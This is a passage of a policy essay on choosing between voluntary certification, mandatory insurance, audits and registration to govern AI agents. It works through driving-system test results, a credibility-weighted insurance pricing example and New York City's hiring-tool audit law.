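Voluntary certification is enough when the buyer would suffer most of the harm and can understand what the certificate means, as when a company chooses an agent to sort its invoices. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside test of an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track. The system showed only 6 of 14 basic driving competencies and crashed about 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Any sensible buyer would avoid it after seeing that result, but pedestrians do not choose the cars that drive past them, so a voluntary certificate would not protect them from a reckless buyer. Certifiers may also be lenient if the companies they test pay them and can switch to another certifier.

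Mandatory insurance is enough when victims can recognize the harm, trace it to the agent, and recover fully with money. An agent that books freight for small businesses might qualify. The premium then gives the company a reason to be careful. For a new agent, an insurer can combine its own short record with the record of similar agents:

expected claim rate = Z × (the agent's own rate) + (1 − Z) × (the rate for similar agents)

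Here Z is n / (n + k), where n is the number of cases the agent has handled and k is the number at which the insurer gives both records equal weight. Suppose k is 20,000, similar agents produce one claim in every 1,000 cases, and each claim costs $20,000. An agent with 5,000 cases and no claims has a Z of 0.2, so the insurer expects 0.8 claims per 1,000 cases and charges $16 a case, before adding its own costs. After 80,000 cases without a claim, Z is 0.8 and the price falls to $4 a case.

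*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies this kind of weighting to self-driving cars that move into new conditions. It cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars produced 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers. Insurance works well for car crashes because the victim usually knows what happened and who owns the car. If an AI agent wrongly renewed a prescription and the drug slowly damaged the patient's kidneys, the patient might never file a claim, so the premium could stay low even for a dangerous agent.

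Audits are enough when customers can't spot mistakes but an auditor can find them in the records, and the company can still correct them. An auditor could compare the tax returns an AI agent prepared with the underlying documents, find a deduction it regularly missed, and have the company file amended returns. Audits are much less useful when a mistake could kill someone before an audit finds it.

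Even for suitable tasks, somebody has to check that the audits happen. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools fall under the law. Researchers who examined 391 employers found published audits from only 18. Few of the others may have used such tools, or many may have ignored the law, and the city cannot tell which without a list of who uses them. Requiring employers to register their tools would provide that list without making anyone wait for permission.
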